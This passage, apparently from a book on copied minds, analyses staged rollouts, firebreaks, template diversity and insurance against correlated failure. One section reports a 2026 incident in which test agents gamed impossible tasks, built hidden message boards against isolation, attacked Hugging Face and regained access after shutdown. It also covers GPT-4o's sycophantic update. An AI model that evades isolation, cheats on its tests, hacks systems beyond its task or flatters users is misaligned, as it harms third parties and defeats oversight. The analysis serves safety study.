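Using different templates still leaves weaknesses that nobody has thought of. An operator can limit the damage from these weaknesses by controlling how many copies encounter anything new at once. In staged exposure, the operator gives a change or a new input to a few copies first, then to progressively larger groups. The first copies are called canary instances, after the birds miners once carried to detect poisonous gas. A firebreak is a barrier that stops a failure from spreading between groups of copies. Staging protects mainly against common-cause failure and firebreaks mainly against contagion, so a large population needs both.

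### The procedure

Suppose an operator wants to give a billion copies of one mind a new training course.

1. Choose canaries at random from the whole population, so that they include different jobs, ages and lengths of service.
2. Set aside a reserve that will never take this course.
3. Give the course to the canaries and send them back to their ordinary work.
4. Wait long enough for any harm to show.
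5. Compare the canaries with copies in similar jobs who have not taken the course, and stop if the canaries' failures exceed a limit fixed beforehand.
6. Otherwise, give the course to a larger group and repeat from step 4, until only the reserve is left.

If harm appears after everyone else has taken the course, the reserve can keep essential services running and investigate. Archived snapshots can't replace the reserve, because somebody unharmed has to decide which ones to restart. The operator should draw a new reserve for each change, so that no group misses every change.

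The wait matters because a harmful course may do nothing until some event sets it off. Suppose it makes copies collapse when they meet a certain kind of customer, which happens to each copy on one working day in 1,000. The chance that at least one of *n* canaries meets the trigger within *t* days is

1 − 0.999ⁿᵗ

For 1,000 canaries, this probability is 63% after one day and 95% after three. If the operator had given the course to all billion copies at once, about a million would have collapsed on the first day.

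### Why canaries are more informative when they are copies

A drug can be safe for the first thousand people who take it and dangerous for the next, because people differ. Copies differ less. Let *p* be the chance that something new harms a given copy, and ρ the failure correlation. By the definition of ρ, the chance that a canary survives and a second copy fails is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ). Dividing by 1 − *p*, the chance that the canary survives, gives the second copy's remaining risk:

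*p*(1 − ρ)

The more alike the copies in a clan are, the more likely they are to fail together, but the more we can learn about the others by testing one. If the correlation ρ between two copies' failures is 0.9, the survival of one as a canary cuts the risk to the other by 90%. If ρ is 0.1, as it might be for two strangers, one's survival cuts the risk to the other by only 10%.

The operator can also start two copies from one snapshot, give the course to only one, and present both with the same customers. On a deterministic emulator, any difference must come from the course. Doctors can't make this comparison because the same patient can't both take a drug and not take it.

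But the copies' similarity also makes extra canaries less useful unless they face different situations, as the thousand canaries in the example did. An operator should therefore vary the canaries' situations before adding more canaries.

### Stage size, waiting time and stopping rule

Small steps limit the harm but take longer. Suppose each stage lasts one day, one failure is enough to stop the release, and each stage is *f* times as large as the one before. If a fault strikes each exposed copy with probability *r* a day, a stage of *n* copies will see about *nr* failures, provided no earlier stage has already revealed the fault. The most damaging rare faults are those that have a good chance of getting through one stage and then strike many copies in the next:

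| Growth at each stage | Stages from 1,000 copies to a billion | Expected failures from the worst rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 | About 4 |
| 100 times | 4 | About 37 |
| 1,000 times | 3 | About 370 |

Expected harm grows roughly in proportion to the size of the step. The table leaves out faults common enough to affect much of the first stage. A course that disables every copy that takes it would harm all 1,000 canaries, so the operator should start with ten.

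When copies meet a trigger at random, 3,000 canaries are as likely to meet it in one day as 1,000 are in three. But adding canaries doesn't reveal a slow-acting fault any sooner. Suppose the course makes copies collapse 30 days after they take it. If there are seven stages of three days each, the last group takes the course on day 18, but the first canary doesn't collapse until day 30, when only the reserve is still safe.

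The operator can only rule out faults that would appear within the waiting period. An emulated canary could run at ten times the others' speed, so that it lives through 30 subjective days in three. This wouldn't reveal a fault tied to a calendar date unless the operator also set the canary's clock forward. To reveal faults that come with age, such as the disorder that struck a whole clan at 60, the canaries need to be older than the other copies.

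Stopping a release at the first failure is impractical for large groups, because some copies will fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose one copy in 10,000 collapses this way each day. Among 100,000 canaries, about ten will collapse on an average day. If the operator stops the release when 20 or more collapse in a day, chance alone will halt it about one day in 290. A course that triples the usual rate will trigger the rule on 98% of days, but only 53% if the course doubles the rate. A lower limit catches more faults but causes more false alarms, and the right limit depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

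The operator should set the limit on failures before the release begins, because afterwards people who have worked on the change for months will find reasons why the first failures don't count.

### How canaries mislead

Canaries, the copies that receive a change first, may never face the conditions ordinary copies face if they work only in an easy test environment. Fresh copies are also poor canaries for a population with ten years' experience, because the change may interact with something the experienced copies have learned and the fresh ones have not.

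Some failures occur only in groups. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together, and recommends starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure. For example, a new trading rule that makes 1,000 canaries sell their shares may hardly move the price, yet could crash the market if a billion copies follow it. Testing on whole teams is better than testing on isolated individuals, but a team can't reveal an effect that occurs only at the scale of a market.

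An attacker who knows which copies are canaries can leave them alone. Choosing canaries at random and in secret makes this harder, but with 1,000 canaries in a population of a billion, an attacker who approaches a million copies at random still has a 37% chance of missing every canary, and one who approaches 100,000 has a 90% chance. An attacker could also send everyone a harmless-looking message whose effect depends on a later event.

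Staging also requires control over what the copies receive. An operator can hold back incoming mail until the canary copies have read it, but not news that the other copies hear from their customers.

### Two releases that went wrong

On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, which watches for attacks. The computers crashed, and many couldn't restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

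CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon program in stages. It tested them on its own computers, then released them to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the files the program used to recognize new threats skipped these stages and went to all customers at once, because the firm wanted to respond quickly to attackers. Customers who had chosen an older version of the program received the faulty file too.

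CrowdStrike had tested this kind of file in March and used several without trouble in April. But the file type had 21 fields, and the program supplied only 20 values. None of the earlier files had made real use of the last field, so none had triggered the fault. The July file used it, and an automatic checker passed the file because of a separate bug. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time many computers needed repair by hand. Since they had crashed almost as soon as they loaded the file, sending it to 1,000 computers ten minutes before the rest would probably have prevented the disaster. The firm has since introduced staged releases for these files.

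OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o failed differently, because the company had tried it on a small group first. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI, its automated tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

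More canaries would hardly have helped, because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. People often like flattery, so the fault looked like an improvement. An operator of copied minds could make a similar mistake. A course that made copies more cheerful and trusting might raise their output in every trial that did not include a swindler. An operator therefore needs some judges who look for unexpected changes, and a rule that lets them delay a release if they have doubts, even when the measured results are good.

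### The contagion threshold

Staging limits how many copies meet a trigger directly, but one failing copy can still spread the failure to others. Suppose that, early in an outbreak, each failing copy would infect *R* others in a population that all came from one template. It might do so by repeating a persuasive argument, for instance. Now replace this population with *k* equally common templates, mixed at random, and suppose that the argument works on only one of them. Only one contact in *k* is then susceptible, so each failing copy infects

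*R*/*k*

others. If *R*/*k* is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last. The total from one initial case averages 1 + *R*/*k* + (*R*/*k*)² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − *R*/*k*). Above 1, the failure can spread through much of the vulnerable template. The usual epidemic equation for the final share infected, *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*/*k*), gives these results for *R* = 5:

| Templates | Infected by each failing copy | Share of the whole population that eventually fails |
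|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 45% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.5 | About two copies in total |

The threshold explains why a modest number of templates can stop contagion, while halving a design's share only slowed the worms that spread between Windows computers. But this result depends heavily on the two assumptions. If the argument also works on a fraction *s* of copies from other templates, each failing copy infects *R*(1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*s*) others. When *R* is 5 and *s* is 0.3, this number never falls below 1.5, however many templates there are. With the same *R*, if copies have 60% of their contacts within their own clan, each failing copy infects at least three others. An operator who assigns each clan to its own building therefore loses most of the protection.

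Firebreaks work even if all the copies are identical. If the operator divides a billion copies into 1,000 groups of a million and blocks all contact between groups, an outbreak that starts in one group can't spread beyond it. Real barriers leak, though. If each infected copy has a one-in-ten-million chance of carrying the failure into another group, a fully infected group of a million will infect 0.1 other groups on average, and the outbreak will soon end. Larger groups need tighter barriers, because with the same leak rate a fully infected group of 100 million would infect ten other groups on average.

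### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked another company. The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

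OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software service they shared. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. By 11 July, agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of one experimental model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

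About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, but most of them probably never had the chance. METR found 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Over 90% of these quickly joined, so at most about 50 of the 500 came from this group. The others must have finished earlier, arrived later or used the board only briefly, and many agents' runs ended together early on 12 July. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Others limited what they did, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher, but they usually continued with the attack.

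Character also doesn't explain why most of the tens of thousands of instances never used the board. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The instances seem to have differed mainly in their circumstances, as you would expect of copies.

The incident involved both contagion and common-cause failure. The share of agents on the board that were attacking Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed there was a way in. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Training had also given the instances a shared tendency to behave this way. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate and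 for probing systems they were not supposed to touch.

That common tendency made the firebreak hard to repair. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, after agents' activity caused an outage. It restarted the tests the next day, and by 8 July new agents had built new boards. At least one of the builders didn't know that another board existed. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain access to OpenAI's systems. A firebreak therefore has to block both live messages between copies and material they leave for later ones, which can still do harm after the template changes.

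OpenAI also had early warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team noticed message-board activity in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI says the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The company stopped the tests on 20 July, 23 days after that alert. The early agents had in effect served as canaries, but no rule required anyone to stop the tests when the agents misbehaved.

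None of the agents raised the alarm either. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it. An operator could fix the second problem by giving every copy a simple way to report trouble.

Some caution is needed with these findings. OpenAI redacted parts of METR's report, though METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is disclosed. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, and the model often adopted the agent's point of view. Some of those agents were instances of the same model, so copies were reviewing copies. OpenAI adds that the agents ran without its usual safeguards, and that in later trials the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut such break-ins more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, an operator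 may learn little from canaries tested in a different setting from the one where the population runs.

### What isolation costs

Preventing copies from communicating also prevents them from helping one another. METR thinks that the agents achieved things together that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have achieved alone. Those agents cooperated for a bad purpose, but a hospital would want its doctors to cooperate in the same way. If each of 1,000 groups had to discover every treatment for itself, patients would die of diseases that another group could already cure.

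Isolation also blocks warnings. In the July incident, one agent tried a risky experiment on its own system and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others had told everyone on the board not to repeat it, so the board that spread the attack also protected its users from a dangerous mistake. A better firebreak would let short warnings through after someone from another template had checked them, and hold back long arguments, programs and instructions. Checking would still delay warnings, and an attacker could disguise a manipulation as a warning.

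Staging delays repairs as well as mistakes. With seven three-day stages, each ten times as large as the last, 90% of the population stays unprotected until day 18. If attackers have a 1% chance each day of exploiting the flaw, they have about a 17% chance of doing so before then. Such a slow release makes no sense if the repair has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing equal damage. One-hour stages would protect almost everyone within six hours and would still catch a fault that crashes copies at once, like CrowdStrike's. The operator would remain exposed to side effects that take longer to appear, which is a good reason to keep the reserve.

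The calculation assumes that one operator controls every copy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that an organisation has this control over its own agents but loses it when they share an environment with other organisations' agents. If 1,000 firms employed the same clan, each could stage its own changes, but none could stop the others from exposing all their copies at once. The firms would need to agree on who may order a pause before the first outbreak occurs.

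### Whether a mind may be a canary

If the copies can suffer, a canary is a person exposed to danger for the benefit of others. The case for allowing this is strong when the alternative is to expose everybody. In the first example, about three of the 1,000 canaries would collapse over three days, whereas a million copies would collapse on the first day of an unstaged release. Before the canaries are drawn, every copy has a much better chance of staying well under the staged plan. Even a copy who is then chosen as a canary faces no more danger than she would have in the unstaged release.

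That argument fails if nobody needs the change. A canary who collapses while testing a course that raises profits by 1% can reasonably complain that the operator could have left everyone alone. The argument is also weak when the operator makes a new copy just to expose her, since she never had a chance of being among the protected. The operator may also be tempted to delete her afterwards. Drawing canaries by lot from the existing population is fairer. It also gives better evidence, because the canaries then resemble the copies they are protecting.

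Consent is difficult but possible. The original person could agree to such a lottery before the copying, though a copy who has lived ten years of her own life should be able to withdraw. Keeping the selection secret protects against attackers, but it also means that a canary can't know she is one. She could still agree to enter the lottery without learning the result until the trial is over, much as patients agree to drug trials without knowing whether they will get the drug.

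Restoring a harmed canary from an earlier snapshot would remove her memory of the collapse, but she would still have gone through it. The operator should therefore begin with tests that involve no mind, such as software checks, and should promise to look after any canary who can't recover.

The agents in the July incident also recruited test subjects from among themselves. According to METR, some agents talked others with little time left into running experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One agent agreed, tried to put it off for two hours, and gave in after another urged it to honour its commitment and said the results would "save hundreds". Whether or not these agents were minds, copied people could easily face the same pressure, especially from others who shared their values and knew what would persuade them. The operator and the other copies both benefit when a canary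 agrees to a test, so someone who gains nothing from the test should have the power to call it off.

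## What redundancy and diversity cost

Staged exposure costs mostly time. An operator who also wants standing protection against a shared failure has to pay for it in computers and lost output, and can buy four different things:

| Purchase | Failures it covers | What it costs | How soon it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies of one template | Broken hardware, local accidents, one copy's slips | Computing time for every extra copy | At once |
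| Several templates at work | Flaws peculiar to one template | Lower output, and the cost of training and testing each template | At once, in the jobs the surviving templates already do |
| Stored templates | Flaws that the stored minds don't share | A little storage, and regular tests and retraining | Once somebody has restarted and briefed them |
| Idle computers | Accidents and attacks that destroy or seize hardware | Rent on machines that produce nothing | As soon as there is a healthy mind to run on them |

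Spare hardware and healthy minds protect against different failures, so neither can replace the other. In Shulman's war example, a superorganism that loses 90% of its members replaces them as it builds new hardware from the spoils of war. It already has the minds in storage, so its recovery depends on computers. If a psychological breakdown disables every copy instead, the computers still work, and the operator needs healthy minds to run on them.

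Stored templates are the cheapest protection against such a breakdown. Their training goes out of date, but at 1,000 times human speed a year of retraining takes about nine hours. The operator also needs a few healthy copies to restart the others. If each working copy can check and restart nine computers a day, 1,000 copies will grow to a billion in six days. Hospitals and power stations can't wait that long, which is the main reason to pay for running several templates at once.

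### What several templates buy

Suppose each template has a 5% chance of failing in some period, independently of the others, and the operator divides the workforce equally among them:

| Templates | Some loss | Loss of half or more | Total loss | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 1 in 400 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1 in 860 | 1 in 3.2 million | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

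Using five templates instead of one makes the operator over four times as likely to lose some copies, but cuts the chance of losing all of them to about three in ten million. The average loss stays at 5%, because each copy still has a one-in-20 chance of failing. Diversity is therefore worthwhile only if losing every copy is more than five times as bad as losing a fifth of them.

One failure that disables every copy usually does more harm than several smaller failures that disable the same number in total, if only because repairs take longer. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* describes this effect in computer networks, where shared flaws disable many machines at once and lengthen the repairs. Suppose technicians can restore a fifth of the copies each week. If a fifth fail, the population loses a fifth of a week's output. If all fail, the last group waits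 five weeks, and the population loses three weeks' output, 15 times as much. The average loss is then 0.15 weeks' output with one template and about 0.055 with five.

If the population can't survive on half its workers, using two templates instead of one raises the chance of disaster from 5% to nearly 10%. The operator should therefore work out how large a loss the population can survive before choosing the number of templates.

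Each essential job also needs a mix of templates. If one clan supplies all the electricians, a failure that disables a fifth of the workforce could still cut off everyone's power. Real templates share some weaknesses, so the true chance of total loss will be higher than the figure in the table.

### The price of less productive templates

The following numbers are invented. An operator has five templates whose copies produce 1, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92 units of output. Using only the best would yield 1 unit per copy, while using all five equally yields 0.96, so diversity costs 4% of output. Suppose the best template has a 0.5% chance each year of failing completely, and that five templates practically eliminate the risk of total failure. If partial failures are cheap to repair, diversity is worth its price when

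0.005 × (cost of total failure) > 0.04

This means that total failure would have to cost more than eight years' output. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Yearly cost of diversity | Total failure must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% of output | 8 years' output |
| Productivity gaps half as large | 2% | 4 years |
| Total failure twice as likely | 4% | 4 years |
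| Each lost fifth takes a year to replace | 4.5% | 9 years |
| Half of all failures strike every template | 4% | 16 years |
| Only the two best templates | 1% | 2 years |

Two templates look worthwhile because both fail in the same year only once in 40,000 years. Adding a third reduces output by another 1% and removes only that remaining risk, so total failure would have to destroy about 400 years' output to justify it. Extinction might well be a loss that large. The third template is also worth adding if the population can't survive on half its workers.

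The operator could also use five templates only in essential jobs and let other work wait for the stored templates after a total failure. If essential jobs account for a tenth of output, diversity costs 0.4% instead of 4%. It is then worth having if keeping those services running during the failure would save more than about ten months' output.

The result also depends on whether years are calendar or subjective. A human attacker works in calendar time, but stress and ageing affect copies in subjective time. If the 0.5% risk is per subjective year and the copies run at 1,000 times human speed, a population with one template will fail about five times per calendar year. Eight subjective years' output then takes only three days to produce, so diversity is worthwhile even if recovery takes only a week.

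Each template also has costs that don't depend on how many copies the operator runs. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, note that organisations that share a system share the work of building it. If a template costs $500 million to develop, the cost per copy is 50 cents with a billion copies and $500,000 with 1,000. An operator with many copies can therefore afford several templates more easily than an operator with few.

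Protecting each template costs money as well. In eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, a security executive at a financial institution says he can't spend his whole budget on diversifying because he would have nothing left to secure the different systems. An operator searching templates for weaknesses would face the same problem. If a search has a 95% chance of finding any particular weakness in one template, dividing the same effort among five templates cuts that chance to 45% in each.

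*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) confirms that diversity hinders attackers less when the versions are of poor quality, especially if their flaws are correlated. But in a mailing-list post, Geer (2005) described a workshop paper which found that adding a second platform reduces the risk from monoculture even if the second is less secure. For example, if the main template fails in 0.5% of years and the backup independently fails in 2%, both will fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average.

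Splitting a fixed amount of training data can be worthwhile for the same reason. For some standard learning problems, Cohen and colleagues favour two weaker programs, each trained on half the data, over one program trained on all of it and used twice.

Diversity may also make up for some of its drawbacks by helping a population discover better ways of working. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* reports simulations in which 1,000 people, one after another, choose whichever of two options has done better so far. If everyone sees all the earlier results, an unlucky start can make them abandon the better option for good. When people were split into groups that saw only their own group's results, the groups together identified the better option more often. The simulated people all reason alike, so an operator could get the same benefit by separating identical copies into groups.

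### Why competition may not buy diversity

Shulman argues that a slightly more productive lineage can outbid the rest for hardware, which is a serious problem for the diversified operator. Suppose competition raises the rent on a computer to 0.99 units of output. A copy of the best template then earns a profit of 0.01, while copies of the other four run at a loss. The diversified operator loses 0.03 per copy on average. With a 0.5% yearly risk, its competitors would go 200 years on average before a correlated failure, and the diversified operator would be bankrupt long before then.

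Part of the benefit of diversity also goes to other people. Weitzman's *Economic Profitability versus Ecological Entropy* analyses the same problem in farming. A farmer who plants more of a widely grown crop makes it likelier that a new disease will evolve to attack it everywhere. The farmer gets the higher yield, but all the other growers share the added risk. Similarly, an employer who adds copies to the largest clan makes a stolen snapshot of that clan more valuable to thieves, and so endangers the clan's other employers.

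*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that competition can make firms too alike even when no disaster happens. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes its top choice, and the second takes the best remaining candidate on its own list.

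If two firms use the same hiring algorithm and it underrates an excellent candidate because she has a gap in her CV, both may miss her. Two separate recruiters would have two chances to notice her. But a firm that gives up the algorithm also gives up its accuracy, and half the time it will be hiring first, when a second opinion doesn't help it.

The result depends on two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either ranking is better, on average, than the person in second place on it. A firm that hires second then does better with a fresh opinion than with the ranking its competitor used.
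- The firm that hires second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because the competitor is then less likely to have taken the best person.

Kleinberg and Raghavan begin the proof with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a recruiter. By the first condition, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does better with its own recruiter. They then improve the algorithm until that firm would do equally well with either. At that point, both firms would do better if they both used recruiters instead of the algorithm, because by the second condition each prefers a competitor with a less accurate ranking. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm does best by using it whatever the other does, but both are still worse off than if neither used it. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

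Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates when the errors in their scores have a normal or Laplace distribution. They don't both hold in Plackett–Luce, another standard model, where sharing a ranking has no effect on the second firm. In one case with 15 candidates and Laplace errors, the second firm did better using its competitor's ranking than an independent one of the same accuracy.

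The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, two firms that share an algorithm can do about 4% worse than two firms with recruiters. In an example with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the loss for any number of firms. They compare the best possible choice of rankings with an equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its own choice. If no candidate has a negative value and each ranking is more likely than not to order any two candidates correctly, the best choice is worth at most twice as much as the equilibrium. The proof has two cases. If candidates whom firms also hire at equilibrium account for at least half of the total value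 under the best choice, the equilibrium is worth at least half of that total. Otherwise, more than half of the total comes from candidates who are still available when the firms that want them choose. Firms could expect to do at least that well by switching to the rankings they would use under the best choice. Since no firm gains by switching, the equilibrium is again worth at least half of the total.

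*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* describes this limit as reassuring because firms will look for independent information whenever it is profitable. That is a good answer to worries about ordinary hiring, but developing an independent source of information can be too expensive for most organisations. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), over 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same résumé-screening service.

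The limit is much less reassuring for copied minds. Kleinberg and Raghavan say their concern applies to any decision-makers who rely on identical evaluations, which would include recruiters from one clan. But a copy that breaks down or obeys a thief can do more harm than it ever did good. Its value is then negative, and the limit no longer applies. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that with negative values, the equilibrium can be harmful overall even when a better choice would be beneficial. Neither model includes a sudden shared failure, so the losses they calculate are in addition to that risk.

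### Caps on a template's share

If competition doesn't produce enough diversity, a government could limit how much of the workforce may come from one template. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* mentions a proposal to ban any one company's algorithm from dominating hiring or lending, and the 2003 report on Microsoft proposed a 50% cap on any one operating system in critical industries. For copied minds, a 20% cap would require at least five templates. A cap is easy to state, and the government doesn't need to know exactly how likely a total failure is to set one.

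Enforcing the cap would be harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as a different template. The owner of the best mind could alter it slightly, register the result as a new person and carry on as before. To prevent this, the government would have to measure how often two templates fail together instead of relying on their names or ancestry.

A cap can also harm the public in ordinary years. If the best surgeon's clan has reached its limit, a hospital must hire surgeons who lose more patients. The cap also makes the best copies scarce. In the example with five templates, a 20% cap would lower the rent on a computer to 0.92, the output of the weakest template's copies. The owner of the best template could then keep a profit of 0.08 on every copy.

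### Levies on large clans

A levy could give that money to the public instead. Suppose employers pay a levy on each copy that rises with the size of its clan, by 0.002 units of output for every percentage point of the workforce the clan supplies. Employers will keep moving to smaller clans until no switch saves them money:

| Output per copy | Share of the workforce | Levy per copy | Output after the levy |
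|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 40% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.98 | 30% | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 0.96 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 0.94 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.92 | 0% | 0 | 0.92 |

Average output is 0.98, so diversity lowers output by 2%. The levy also raises about 6% of output, which the government can spend on reserves or return to employers. Hospitals can still hire the best surgeons if they are willing to pay for them.

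A government could use a formula from ecology to judge whether this mixture is diverse enough. If *q* is a clan's share of the workforce, the entropy of the population is

*H* = −Σ *q* log *q*

where the sum covers all the clans. Weitzman shows that, in a model of crops and disease, this measures resistance to the failure of the whole system. With natural logarithms, e^*H* is the number of equal clans that would have the same entropy. For the shares in the table, it is about 3.6. But the formula considers only the clans' sizes, so it would give a high score to five clans with the same weakness.

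The main objection to a levy is that nobody knows the right rate. The government should base it on the risk that each extra copy imposes on everyone else, but that risk depends on the chance of total failure, which ordinary testing measures worst. If the rate is too low, employers will pay it and keep using one template, and if it's too high, they will hire less capable workers for very little extra safety. Owners could also evade the levy, as they could a cap, by registering slightly altered copies as a new clan.

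### Competition between countries

Caps and levies become harder to maintain when other countries don't have them. Shulman argues that regulation could be costly enough to affect international competition, and that an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks. Suppose a country gives up 4% of its output for diversity and therefore grows 4% more slowly. When its rival has doubled 25 times, the country will have doubled only 24 times and will be half the rival's size. If the rival doubles every two weeks, this will happen within a year. Over that year, the rival has only about a 0.5% chance of the total failure that would justify the more cautious policy. Shulman thinks countries might drop their regulations to avoid falling behind.

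A treaty could prevent this if each country could check that the others were complying. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams with copies from each government's own lineage. Every inspector could raise the alarm independently, and regularly restoring the inspectors from saved states would stop them from carrying secrets home. Mixing lineages also gives some protection against a universal exploit. But if each country supplies copies of only one template, an attacker who can manipulate that template can corrupt all of that country's inspectors at once.

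### Public reserves

A government that can't slow its own economy could still maintain a public reserve of stored templates, some idle computers and a small staff from several clans, kept apart from everyone else. Its great advantage is that private employers can keep using the most productive template. The staff of 1,000 in the earlier example would be a millionth of a population of one billion, so the idle computers would probably account for most of the cost.

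The public has a good economic reason to pay. In a review of research on crops, Di Falco describes their genetic diversity as an impure public good, meaning that it benefits both the farmer and everybody else. Farmers will therefore grow some variety for their own sake, but probably less than would be best for the public. A stored template is even harder to fund privately, since it earns its owner nothing until a disaster, when everyone will want to use it.

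The reserve could make a disaster more likely, however, because employers who expect the government to rescue them have less reason to diversify. It would also attract thieves. Anyone who broke in would get snapshots of the minds the population was relying on, and could rehearse attacks on all of them. Splitting the reserve among several sites with different guards would make it harder to steal everything, though it would give thieves more places to try.

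The reserve gives its staff dangerous power. After a total failure, they would decide which minds ran on nearly all the world's computers, and they might choose themselves. The government could require staff from at least three clans to approve any large restart, but each added approval makes the reserve more likely to fail to start when people need it.

A reserve that nobody tests may not work. Its minds might no longer run on current emulators, or might not understand the machines they are supposed to repair. The operator should regularly restart a few of them and have them run a real hospital or power station for a day. These drills would reduce output somewhat and might harm patients if they went badly. The stored people should also have agreed to them beforehand, since each drill would wake them in a world that had changed while they were stored.

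## Insuring and pricing correlated risk

A reserve of stored minds can get hospitals working again after a shared failure, but people usually buy insurance to cover what they lose in the meantime. An insurer collects a small premium from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. This works well when losses are independent but badly when they happen together, even if the average loss is the same.

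### The price of failing together

In a hypothetical example, an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a 1-unit claim, so it expects to pay 100 units a year. It wants to be able to pay every claim in 99.9% of years, so it holds capital beyond the expected losses. Its shareholders want an 8% annual return for putting that capital at risk.

If the losses are independent, the yearly number of claims has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, and does not exceed about 132 in 99.9% of years. The insurer therefore needs 32 units of capital, which cost 2.6 units a year. Divided among the policies, that cost adds 0.00026 to the expected loss of 0.01, so the premium is about 0.0103.

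Now suppose the policies all cover copies of one template, and every copy fails in the same year, once a century on average. The insurer must be ready to pay 10,000 units, so it needs 9,900 units of capital, which cost 792 a year. The premium per policy is therefore 0.01 + 0.0792, or about 0.089. Customers pay nearly nine times as much to insure the same expected loss.

If the policies are divided equally among several templates, and each template fails as a whole with a 1% chance, independently of the others, the premium falls between these extremes:

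| Templates | Loss the insurer must be able to pay | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 (all policies independent) | 132 | 0.0103 |

The 99.9% standard doesn't account for losses rarer than one year in 1,000. If the single template fails only once in 2,000 years, the rule requires no capital at all. The insurer can charge 0.0005 per policy and collect 5 units a year, but it will be unable to pay the 10,000 it owes when the template fails. A stricter standard, expected shortfall, is based on the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years. Half of those years bring a loss of 10,000 and half bring none, so the insurer would have to be able to pay 5,000. The premium would rise to about 0.04, or 80 times the expected loss, and customers would still get only half of what they were owed after a failure.

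Past claims are also a poor guide to the right premium. When losses are independent, the insurer sees about 100 claims every year and soon learns whether its premium is right. But if all the copies share one template with a 1% annual risk of failure, the insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Its managers might decide that copies are very safe and cut the premium, and a competitor that kept charging 0.089 would lose customers to it.

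### Correlation within a firm and between firms

Insurers faced this problem with computer worms. Böhme and Kataria's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (2006) distinguishes correlated failures among computers within one firm from correlated failures across the separate firms an insurer covers. A dishonest employee can disable much of one firm's network but usually can't affect other firms' networks. The Mydoom email virus, by contrast, infected an estimated million computers around the world within five days.

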